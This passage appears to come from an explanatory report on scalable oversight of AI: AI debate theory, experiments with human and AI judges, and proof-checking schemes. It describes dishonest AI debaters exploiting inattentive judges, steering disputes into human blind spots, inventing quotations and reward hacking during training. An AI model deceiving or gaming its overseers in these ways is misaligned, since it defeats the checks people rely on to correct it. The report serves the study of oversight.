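Rewards and feedback made people better at the puzzles, but the chatbot's errors lowered accuracy at least as much as before. Compared with having no chatbot, having one that was wrong lowered accuracy by 12 points in the first group and 19 in the second. Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, and the feedback let participants discover that the chatbot was unreliable more quickly than ordinary users usually would.

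Access to an AI can also keep people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model that nearly always got these details wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%.

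Another experiment tested whether money would restore their caution. Participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and could decline at no cost. A reminder of these stakes appeared before every question. Among people with access to the AI, those with money at stake asked for its advice less often than those without, and they declined 8% of questions rather than 2%. People without AI declined 41% with the same stakes.

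Those with the AI were right only 16% of the time. They lost about 6 cents per question on average and would have done better to decline every question, but they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. More capable models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the experiments show how people behave when an AI is wrong but don't measure how often it will mislead them.

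In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the advice and 35% when they didn't, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice. An accurate warning that the AI is unreliable on such questions might have made them more cautious, but the model would first have to identify the questions it was likely to get wrong.

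## What does the theory of debate assume about the judge?

The chatbots in these experiments had no opponent to point out their mistakes. Debate adds an opponent, and much of the hope for it rests on mathematical proofs about how little the judge then has to do. Theorists have to replace the human judge with a simpler model before they can prove anything about her.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaced the human judge with a fast computer program that reads a statement and outputs true or false. Suppose an AI called Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She must also state how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and a second AI, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits it again, and after about 30 rounds the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has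 to check some additions and whether that number is prime. With perfect debaters, such a judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models the human judge as an oracle, the computer science term for a source that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. The paper uses an oracle because nobody can write a program that makes some human judgments, such as whether a contract is fair. The oracle answers any question in one step. It may answer the same question differently on different occasions, but each answer is independent of the others.

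An oracle answers every question without effort, however hard it is. It doesn't get tired, so its thousandth answer is as good as its first, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Nobody pays it, and it has nothing to gain or lose. Only Alice and Bob have payoffs in the theory of debate, whereas the auditor in the inspection game described earlier also had payoffs and sometimes did better by not checking.

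### A billion steps and 33 bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) the judge must inspect to reach the right answer, whatever the dishonest debater does.

In their method, called cross-examination, Alice breaks a calculation into elementary steps that each combine two bits into one, and writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks only at that step. If its rule is "output 1 only if both inputs are 1" and Alice has written that 1 and 0 give 1, Bob wins. If the step is correct, Alice wins.

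The judge has to read Bob's message to find the step, and then three more bits, namely the step's result and its two inputs. The total is at most

log₂(number of steps) + 3.

Bob needs 30 bits to identify one step among a billion, because a billion is about 2³⁰, and the judge reads 33 bits in all. For a trillion steps, she reads 43 bits. No method could do much better, because the judge must read at least 20 bits when the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input.

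This makes a busy judge's work much easier. If Bob has found the wrong growth rate in the report on a second clinic, a councillor can go straight to the table and see that it describes another town. She doesn't have to read the other 99 claims or guess which ones might be wrong. A developer who needs only one careful verdict per debate can also afford to hire a specialist.

But the 33 bits are a poor measure of her work. Software can follow Bob's pointer, so she only has to check the disputed step, but in a medical or legal argument that step may be a paragraph that takes ten minutes to understand. The theorem covers exactly defined calculations, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when steps depend on human values. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw.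 Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

### When the judge doesn't look

The outcome now depends on the judge's inspection of one step. Suppose Alice makes a false claim and Bob correctly points to the error. The judge is always right when she looks, but with probability w she accepts the step without looking. The false claim then wins with probability w, however good Bob is. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and an equally careless judge would let 86% of false claims win. Real judges would probably do better, because Bob tells them where to look.

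A judge who overlooks errors at the same rate with or without Bob's help would sometimes do better without him. If a short argument contains five errors and she overlooks each with a probability of 50%, she misses all five only 3% of the time when she reads the whole argument. In the debate, she checks only the one error Bob points to, so the false claim wins half the time. But she couldn't read the whole argument if it had a billion steps.

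What the judge does when she doesn't look also matters. The table assumes that she doesn't look in 40% of debates, and that a dishonest Bob objects to a correct step whenever Alice's claim is true.

| When she doesn't look, the judge | False claims that win | True claims that lose |
|---|---|---|
| sides with Alice | 40% | 0% |
| flips a coin | 20% | 20% |
| sides with Bob | 0% | 40% |

Siding with Bob would make sense when accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one. But if developers train Bob on such verdicts, Bob will learn to object to everything.

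In the 2023 design, people judge debates only while developers are training the two AIs. Afterwards, users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. This limits the damage an inattentive judge can do. If she sides with Alice whenever she doesn't look, true claims always win and false ones win only some of the time, so training still favours honesty. But the training signal is much weaker. If she accepts 95% of disputed steps without looking, a false claim loses only one debate in twenty. Bob also gets little reward for finding errors and may never learn to find them, in which case users can infer very little from his silence.

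### Asking more people

One remedy is to have many people judge the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an AI, Alice, that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and must predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is clear, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

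The theorem is attractive because the number of votes it requires doesn't grow with the length of the review, but that number is enormous. If a small change in how people answer changes the final result by no more than the same amount, the published formula requires about 20 million votes for a single disputed step. At 46 seconds per vote and $12 an hour, those votes would cost about $3 million. This calculation shows that "a constant number of queries" can be very large, but it isn't a forecast of the actual cost, because constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary and a practical version could accept a rougher estimate.

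Extra votes cancel out random lapses, but they don't help much when most people accept by default, as the residents did when they voted on the council's figure. In the caffeine protocol they don't help at all, because Alice wins by predicting what the raters will say. Suppose Alice includes a badly flawed study, and 70% of raters accept it without reading it. The other 30% read it carefully and spot the flaw 90% of the time, so only 27% of all raters call the study flawed. If Alice predicts 27%, more votes will confirm the prediction, and the flawed study will stay in the review.

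In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how to verify an AI's work by spot checks, without a second AI to debate it, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed. They suggest making tasks robust in this way by rephrasing the question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing may help a judge who was misled by the wording, but a judge who isn't reading will accept both versions.

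### Allowing for a fraction of wrong answers

Another proposal deals with systematic human error, where people are wrong about the same question every time. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Bob may then overturn the human answers to up to that fraction of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument survives these changes.

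Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and human judges would agree that 66 of them do. If ε is 5%, Bob can overturn four of those judgments. That leaves 62, still a majority, so Alice wins. If only 50 papers supported the conclusion, Bob could defeat the claim by overturning one.

Bob has to follow a fixed rule for which answers to overturn, since otherwise Bob could overturn any inconvenient answer. A list of all possible questions would be far too long, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of Bob to decide, for each question, whether to overturn the answer. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it overturns too many answers.

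The difficulty is deciding what counts as "all questions". If ε is 5% of the questions people ordinarily face, and there are a million of those, Bob could overturn 50,000 answers. These could include the answers about all 99 papers, so Alice might never win even with a true claim. A low error rate on ordinary questions also wouldn't guarantee a low error rate in debates, because the debaters choose which questions reach the judge. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, training may teach a dishonest debater to steer every dispute into that 1%.

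The alternative is to count only the questions that come up in debates between trained AIs, which developers can at least observe. They could give a sample to teams of experts with plenty of time and see how often ordinary judges had been wrong. Where even experts can't establish the truth, developers can't measure ε directly. They could instead raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly, but that shows how much error the work can tolerate, not how much people make.

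Inattention only partly fits the assumption. If a judge's lapses are random, asking again removes most of them, and the remaining error rate may well be below ε. But a judge who accepts every step by default is wrong as often as Alice is, so her error rate depends on Alice. Suppose only 30 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, and Alice misreports 36 others. If asked about each paper, this judge would approve all 66 that Alice says are supportive, an error rate of 36%. Bob can overturn four of those judgments, which leaves 62, enough for the false claim to win. Setting ε at 36% wouldn't solve the problem, because Alice could then misreport more papers, and Bob's objections would defeat more true claims.

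#### Several chances to catch a lie

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that works better when the judge looks only some of the time. Alice loses at once if her claim is too sensitive to small errors, as it would be if she said that only 50 of 99 papers supported it. Otherwise Bob picks at random one of the papers she says support it, and the judge checks that paper. If Alice says 66 papers support a conclusion that most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a misreported paper without knowing which they are.

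A careful judge catches the lie about 95% of the time with 11 repetitions. If she accepts 80% of the false papers she sees, she needs about 60 repetitions to do as well. Her inattention makes more repetitions necessary but doesn't ruin the debate, because a robust claim can't be false in just one place. This assumes that she looks afresh each time. Repetition doesn't help if she never looks, and 60 repetitions in a row may make a careful judge careless. The number of repetitions needed also multiplies if each paper needs its own debate. With five levels of such debates, the chance of reaching a false step in one run falls from one in four to about one in a thousand.

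### How openly researchers state the assumption

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they called it an empirical question whether people are good enough judges. They warned that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that they might not be able to follow a debate of 100 statements. It would therefore be unfair to accuse them of quietly relying on a diligent judge. They also noted that human time is expensive, and proposed training a model to predict human verdicts so that it could judge most debates. A model trained on careless verdicts will produce careless verdicts too.

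A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) made the judge the main subject of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They suspected that debate would correct the biases of judges above a certain level of ability and worsen the biases of judges below it. They listed seven research questions, including how well untrained people judge, whether training improves them and whether teams do better than individuals. None is about whether judges will make an effort. They also thought that aligning a very advanced AI might take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. It would be hard to recruit that many enthusiasts.

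They had a reasonable reply to worries about poor judges. A company can train its judges and dismiss those who give bad answers, although it can't dismiss its users.

More recent research plans mention attention directly. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention among the causes of systematic error in human ratings. Its research questions include whether giving raters more time is worth getting fewer ratings, whether people can tell which choices deserve the time, and how to keep auditors alert when nearly everything they see is fine. Voudouris and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, argue that developers rely on human judgments at every stage of training and that researchers have studied these judgments far too little.

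Researchers have been open about the limits of human ability and, increasingly, of human attention, but they have written much less about motivation. Pay is not among the agenda's research questions, although a judge with good eyesight, a quiet room and plenty of time may still click "accept" without checking if nobody will ever know. Some theorists also describe their results in ways that are easy to misunderstand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the human work needed for oversight grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem, but they are counting the bits a judge must read and assuming that she does read them.

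Theorists have begun to question the oracle model, but for other reasons. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment purely as an oracle can do substantially better than theirs on the problems they study. They conclude that further progress requires a different model of the judge, one that would let debates settle harder questions, perhaps by exploiting some structure in how people judge. Including boredom in the model would instead weaken the theorems. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that the oracle model also omits how people respond to framing. A debater with several true arguments that would all win can choose the one that also nudges the judge towards some unrelated belief. The verdict is still correct, so this influence does not count as a failure in a theory that considers only verdicts.

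### Quality and human time

One view is that human overseers will struggle more often with the number of an AI's actions than with actions no human could ever understand, which discussions of scalable oversight often imagine. A person could evaluate any one action given long enough, but nobody has time to do this for all of them. A programmer might need a day to be sure that a change to a large program is safe, and the AI may produce a hundred changes a day. On this view, scalable oversight is a trade-off between the quality of checking and the human time it takes, and a method such as debate is useful if it gives better checking for the same time.

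With 100 hours of judges' time, a developer can get 6,000 one-minute verdicts or 200 half-hour verdicts. Debate theory counts the same number of queries for a one-minute verdict as for a half-hour one, but w is probably much higher for the one-minute verdict. If a minute is too short to understand the disputed step, the 6,000 verdicts may mostly record which debater sounded better. The 200 careful verdicts might then be more useful, particularly if larger models learn more from each one. Developers who assume that training always needs huge numbers of quick ratings may therefore be collecting the wrong kind.

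Delay matters as well as total time. During training, a developer can often wait for a careful verdict, although some training methods work less well when feedback arrives late. But an agent that needs permission to change a live database has to stop until the reviewer answers.

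## Who were the judges in scalable oversight experiments?

The theory of debate assumes a judge who always answers. Experimenters have to recruit real people and decide how much to pay them, how to train them and whose answers to discard. Those decisions affect how far the results apply to an ordinary lay checker.

In the first experiments, people were both the debaters and the judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a hard question about a long text. The judges had not read the whole text, and the arguments did not make them more accurate, whether they read one turn or two. Michael and colleagues (2023) ran longer debates about stories that the judges could see only through short quotations revealed by the debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy.

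Later experimenters replaced the human debaters with AI models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hired and trained a small group of judges for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two studies from October 2026, one by Carro and colleagues and the other titled *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, recruited hundreds of people on Prolific instead.

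| | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirements | Fluent English, strong general reasoning | English as first language, approval rating of at least 95% | Fluent English, approval rating of 100% |
| Pay | $35 an hour | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour on average, depending on the condition | $18 an hour, plus $0.50 for a right verdict |
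| Training | One week, with feedback | None reported | One practice debate, with feedback |
| Steps to make judges read | A written explanation of every verdict | Speeches of at most 100 words, then an attention check | A timer on every turn, then a question about the story |
| Judges removed | 9 of 30 | About 180 of 690, some of them at random | 31 of 400 |
| Right after a debate | 88% | 57.6% | 51% |

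The last row can't show how much the treatment of judges matters, because each study also used a different task.

### Trained judges

Khan and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judges couldn't see the story, but software marked the quotations that matched it. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

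The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, a company that finds workers by referral. In the first week, each judge answered 24 easy questions and learned the right answer after each one. In the second week, they answered 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as poor. They didn't use accuracy to choose, but they found afterwards that ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order. The remaining 21 practised for five weeks in smaller experiments before the main one.

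Even these judges were sometimes inattentive. The researchers read all the debates in which a judge had chosen the wrong answer, about 12% of the total, to find out why. Inattention, such as misreading the debate or missing key evidence, contributed to a quarter of the errors, or about 3% of all debate verdicts. Poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to two thirds of the errors, so with judges this good, better debaters would have helped more than better judges.

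In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent brings out that evidence. Of the 16 judges who filled in a feedback form, 12 found debates easier to judge. An opponent may therefore reduce both the skill and the effort that checking takes, and the reduced effort would matter even more to someone with little patience.

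### Judges from Prolific

The judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were closer to ordinary lay checkers. One debate was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Judges had to choose between the true statement, that the government had banned the flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one, that it had paid for exploratory research and then decided they weren't viable. One debater pointed to Concorde. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The researchers told the judges not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which story sounded more likely.

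Each judge chose a statement before and after reading. Of the 92 judges in the main debate condition, 38 (41.3%) were right before reading and 53 (57.6%) were right after. Of the 80 in the consultancy condition, 41 were right before and 39 after. Judges' average confidence nevertheless rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

After a debate, 19 of the 54 judges who had been wrong switched answers, compared with only 4 of the 38 who had been right. Guessing again would probably also have improved the group's accuracy, because it started below 50%, but judges who had been right would then have switched about as often as those who had been wrong. After a consultancy, about two in five switched whether they had been right or wrong, as one would expect if people were following the consultant whichever side it took.

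A score of 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than chance. Another 127 people read the same kind of debate, and 80 of them answered correctly before discussing it as a group. In total, 133 of 219 people were right, which is very unlikely to be luck. Debate seems to have helped these judges, but they were still wrong about 40% of the time.

Unequal pay weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. The debate judges earned an average of £16.93 an hour and the consultancy judges £11.48, because the researchers changed the pay during the project. Some of the difference may only mean that people finished one task faster than expected. But if better pay made the debate judges more careful, the comparison would make debate look better than it is.

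### Timers and a bonus

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes the most determined attempt to make judges read. In each debate, two AI debaters accused different suspects from one of four detective stories. The judges saw the debate but not the story. In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick: it kept returning to its opening point, used logical fallacies, used professional-sounding jargon or made its argument longer than necessary.

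Judges first had to pass a test on the instructions. Anyone who failed it twice was dismissed without pay and is not among the 400 in the table. The minimum reading times totaled only 61 to 83 seconds per debate because they assumed a speed of 600 words a minute, much faster than most people read. Judges could also wait for the timer to finish without reading. The researchers later excluded 29 people who had read at more than 400 words a minute, and two who couldn't say what had happened in the story.

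Among the remaining 369 judges, the tricks still moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% range of 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick didn't backfire with any of six AI judges and changed the verdict of at least one, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. Judges were also poor at noticing the tricks. About 55% reported biased arguing when there was a trick, and 49% did when there was none.

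More seriously, only 190 of the 369 judges (51%) named the right culprit, about as good as random guessing. Yet these judges had an incentive to be right, had spent at least a minute on the debate and had passed the checks. The task was hard, partly because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle most often blamed. Lack of effort explains the result poorly, and a larger bonus would probably not have fixed it.

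Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers treat this difference as an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story. There were only four stories, so the two in which the truthful side went first may just have been easier.

The evidence judges relied on may matter more than how long they spent on the task. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the culprit's high heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence like this to explain their verdict, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 had focused on an innocent colonel with large pockets. Telling judges to look for physical evidence first might help, but these judges chose their own reasons, and in another of the stories those who relied on physical evidence did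 slightly worse.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues also asked people about the general topic before the debate, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 62% to 70% among people whose general belief was right, and from 20% to 44% among those whose belief was wrong. Debate seemed to help the mistaken judges more, though the groups were too small to be sure, and most of the mistaken judges still chose the wrong statement.

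*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia et al., AAAI 2026) tested how people judge a model's answers after being told that it is usually, but not always, right. Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong.

This is closer to everyday use than most debate experiments, in which the AI defends a wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed everything the AI said would score 50% in those experiments, but 95% with an AI that is right 95% of the time. That is better than the trained judges' 88%. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether an oversight method does better than simply trusting the model.

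### What exclusions do to the results

To test whether debate helps people who read it, an experimenter has to exclude those who didn't. But the results then describe people who were selected, paid and pushed to pay attention, which is easy to forget when a paper's summary says that "human judges" did better after a debate.

None of the three studies reports results that include the excluded judges, and none tests whether pay affected accuracy. Carro and colleagues also don't report how long judges spent reading, or how many of the roughly 180 people they removed had failed the attention check, finished too quickly or been dropped at random to balance the groups.

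A simple calculation shows what inattentive judges could do to the main comparison. If some judges guess at random, the difference between debate and consultancy becomes

difference among attentive judges × share of judges who are attentive.

Among the judges whom Khan and colleagues kept, debate's advantage was 10 points. If they had also kept the nine they removed, and all nine had guessed, it would have been 7 points. If only 20% of judges paid attention, as in the earlier example of residents voting on a council's figure, it would be 2 points, and an experimenter would need more than 25 times as many verdicts to detect it as to detect a 10-point advantage.

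It is optimistic to assume that inattentive judges guess at random, because they may favour whichever side speaks first or writes more. Inattention might protect them from some tricks, such as jargon they don't read, but they can still be swayed by an argument's length, which they can see at a glance.

Exclusions can also distort a comparison if one condition bores people more than the other. Suppose debates are duller to read than consultancies, so more debate judges fail the attention check. The remaining debate judges will be unusually patient, and debate will look better than it is. Doctors who test a drug avoid this by counting every patient they assigned to it, including those who stopped taking it. Debate researchers could do the same at no cost by publishing a second set of results that includes everyone who started. To measure the effect of motivation, they would have to randomly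 assign judges to different bonuses and have them read the same debates.

### When the developer chooses the judges

Irving and Askell's reply that a company can train its judges and dismiss bad ones also applies to inattentive judges. Khan and colleagues showed that this is practical. Their judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 verdicts, or roughly nine minutes per verdict, which costs about $5.40 at $35 an hour. The untrained judges in the detective study cost nearly as much, at $4.50 to $5 each, because each had to complete instructions and a practice round before giving a single verdict. Ten thousand verdicts from trained judges would cost about $54,000, which is little for a company that trains large models.

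This is a good defence of debate as a way to train or test a model, because the developer then decides who judges. A laboratory could also use hired judges to review a sample of verdicts from a cheaper source. The defence doesn't cover people whom nobody has screened, such as a chatbot user who sees two competing arguments on her phone, an employee who has to approve an agent's plan before lunch, or a volunteer who rates notes on a social network. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* also warns that showing users both sides would not necessarily make them harder to mislead.

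Khan and colleagues selected judges by agreement, which has the same weakness as peer prediction. If most recruits prefer long arguments, the method keeps those who share that preference. Agreement happened to track accuracy in their experiment, and they could confirm this because they had the answers. A developer supervising a model on questions no human can answer couldn't check whether the judges who agreed were also accurate.

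### Voting and discussion after a debate

If one judge's verdict is unreliable, a laboratory can collect several. Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on each question and gave more weight to confident judges, which raised accuracy after a debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling worked so well partly because each judge read a newly generated debate, so a weak argument from the honest side in one debate misled only one judge.

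Carro and colleagues tried the same with weaker judges. They put together 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority answer, without holding a real vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The weighted results are the study's best for human judges, but after the debate, weighting gave the right answer in only two more groups out of 72.

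After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 31 of the 36 groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but in only 16 of the 36 where most had started with the wrong one.

In another condition, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An employer who holds a meeting to settle a doubtful case may likewise get more confident judgments that are no more accurate.

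Whether judges' confidence helps predict their accuracy seems to depend on the task. When they were at least 75% confident, the trained judges were right 94% of the time, and the judges Carro and colleagues recruited were right about 74% of the time. But in the detective study, judges who gave either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, so weighting votes by confidence would not have helped.

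### AI judges

Developers can afford good human judges for thousands of verdicts, but training a model can take millions. So they often train on verdicts from another AI model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, gives the best reason for optimism. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted, compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another 2026 project, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge made a model more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

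*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made no difference on code and logic tasks, where the debaters had no such advantage.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the table shows how often each judge chose the true statement.

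| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma and the human judges are too large to put down to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising aid for people but an uncertain one for weaker AI judges. That is a fair summary of the benefit of debate, but every AI judge except Gemma was far more accurate than the people, even after debate had made it less accurate. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so a developer who wanted the right answers to these questions should have asked a model without holding a debate.

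Oversight matters most when the judge doesn't know the answer, and the older study, by Khan and colleagues, is more informative about that case. Its AI judge could not see the story either. It was right 48% of the time on its own, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate, which was still well below the trained people's accuracy. All these AI judges are older than the best current models, which may follow arguments better but would also face stronger debaters.

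An AI judge can also fail in ways that look like carelessness. Under Khan and colleagues' first instructions, their AI judge gave invented quotations as much weight as genuine ones, although the debate labelled which were which. Swapping the labels hardly changed its accuracy. More explicit instructions led it to discount invented quotations. A person who overlooks such labels affects only her own verdicts, but an AI judge with this flaw would repeat it in every debate, and the debaters would learn to invent quotations.

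Using more AI judges was no substitute for using a better one. When Carro and colleagues assigned opinions to the judges in advance, panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed different models, from 58% to 64%. The researchers had also given those models different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

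A developer who relies on AI judges therefore still needs some people to find where those judges go wrong. Reviewing 1% of a million verdicts would take 10,000 human verdicts, which a large laboratory could pay for. But a random 1% would contain few examples of a rare flaw, so the developer would also have to search for debates the AI judge is especially likely to get wrong.

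## What should an AI have to prove about its own work?

Judges in debate experiments had an opponent to help them find an AI's mistakes, but they still had to work out who was right. A designer can shift more of that work onto the AI by giving it the burden of proof, which means that others will reject its claims unless it supplies evidence for them. Drug companies already have to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, and a regulator can keep the drug off the market without showing that it is harmful.

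A burden of proof has to specify the evidence required, who supplies it and what happens if it is missing before it can work as a design rule. "Cite your sources" leaves most of this unspecified. For the town council's report on a second clinic, a usable rule might require the AI to attach the source table to every population figure, and software to delete any figure without a table, along with everything calculated from it.

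The default matters most when the checker is passive. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker carefully examines one answer in ten. If answers take effect unless she objects, 90 wrong ones get through. Now suppose answers take effect only after software confirms the evidence for them. If the AI can supply acceptable evidence for 80% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, 720 right answers and 5 wrong ones take effect.

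| Rule | Right answers used | Wrong answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the checker objects | 900 | 90 |
| Reject unless software confirms the evidence | 720 | 5 |

The second rule gives the same result whether the checker is alert, tired or absent. But it discards 180 right answers to stop 85 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably the case for drug doses but not for film recommendations.

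Rejecting an AI's claims by default doesn't help if a bored person can accept them with a click. Permission prompts already reject commands by default, yet Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones. Whether a claim is accepted has to depend on something other than the checker's patience.

### Proofs a computer can check

Some programs, called certifying algorithms, produce a short proof with each answer. Suppose a couple want to seat 200 wedding guests in two rooms so that nobody shares a room with someone they have quarrelled with, and a program reports that this is impossible. There are far too many arrangements for the couple to try them all. A certifying program would also list a ring of guests, for instance Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve, each of whom has quarrelled with the next, and Eve with Ann. If Ann is in the first room, Ben has to be in the second, Cara in the first,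 Dev in the second and Eve in the first, with Ann. The couple can confirm the answer by checking that those five quarrels happened.

If an arrangement exists, the program prints it, and the couple check that no two guests who have quarrelled are in the same room. One of these two certificates always exists, because the task is impossible only if some ring of quarrels has an odd number of guests. The couple don't need to know how the program works or who wrote it, since a wrong answer can't come with a valid certificate, but they do need to have typed in the right list of quarrels.

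Proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, lets a computer check that a program from a stranger is safe to run. The program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a safety policy, such as never reading memory that belongs to other programs. The computer that receives the program checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid for it. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The proof may be hard to find, but the user doesn't have to do anything. But somebody has to write the policy in advance, and a program that obeys it can still be useless.

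Mathematicians now have to check AI work on a large scale. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without an AI's help. Few people have more skill or more reason to check that proof than she does, so a lay checker would have no chance with the paper alone.

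When a proof is written in Lean, a computer checks every step, and people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless Lean version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement, but nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the AI could then prove the wrong thing.

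Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the collection's formal statements with the papers, although the post gives no reason to expect failures.

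The comparison requires an expert and can take a long time. For example, the formal statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. But one expert has to do this only once for each theorem, however long the proof is, and everyone else can rely on the result.

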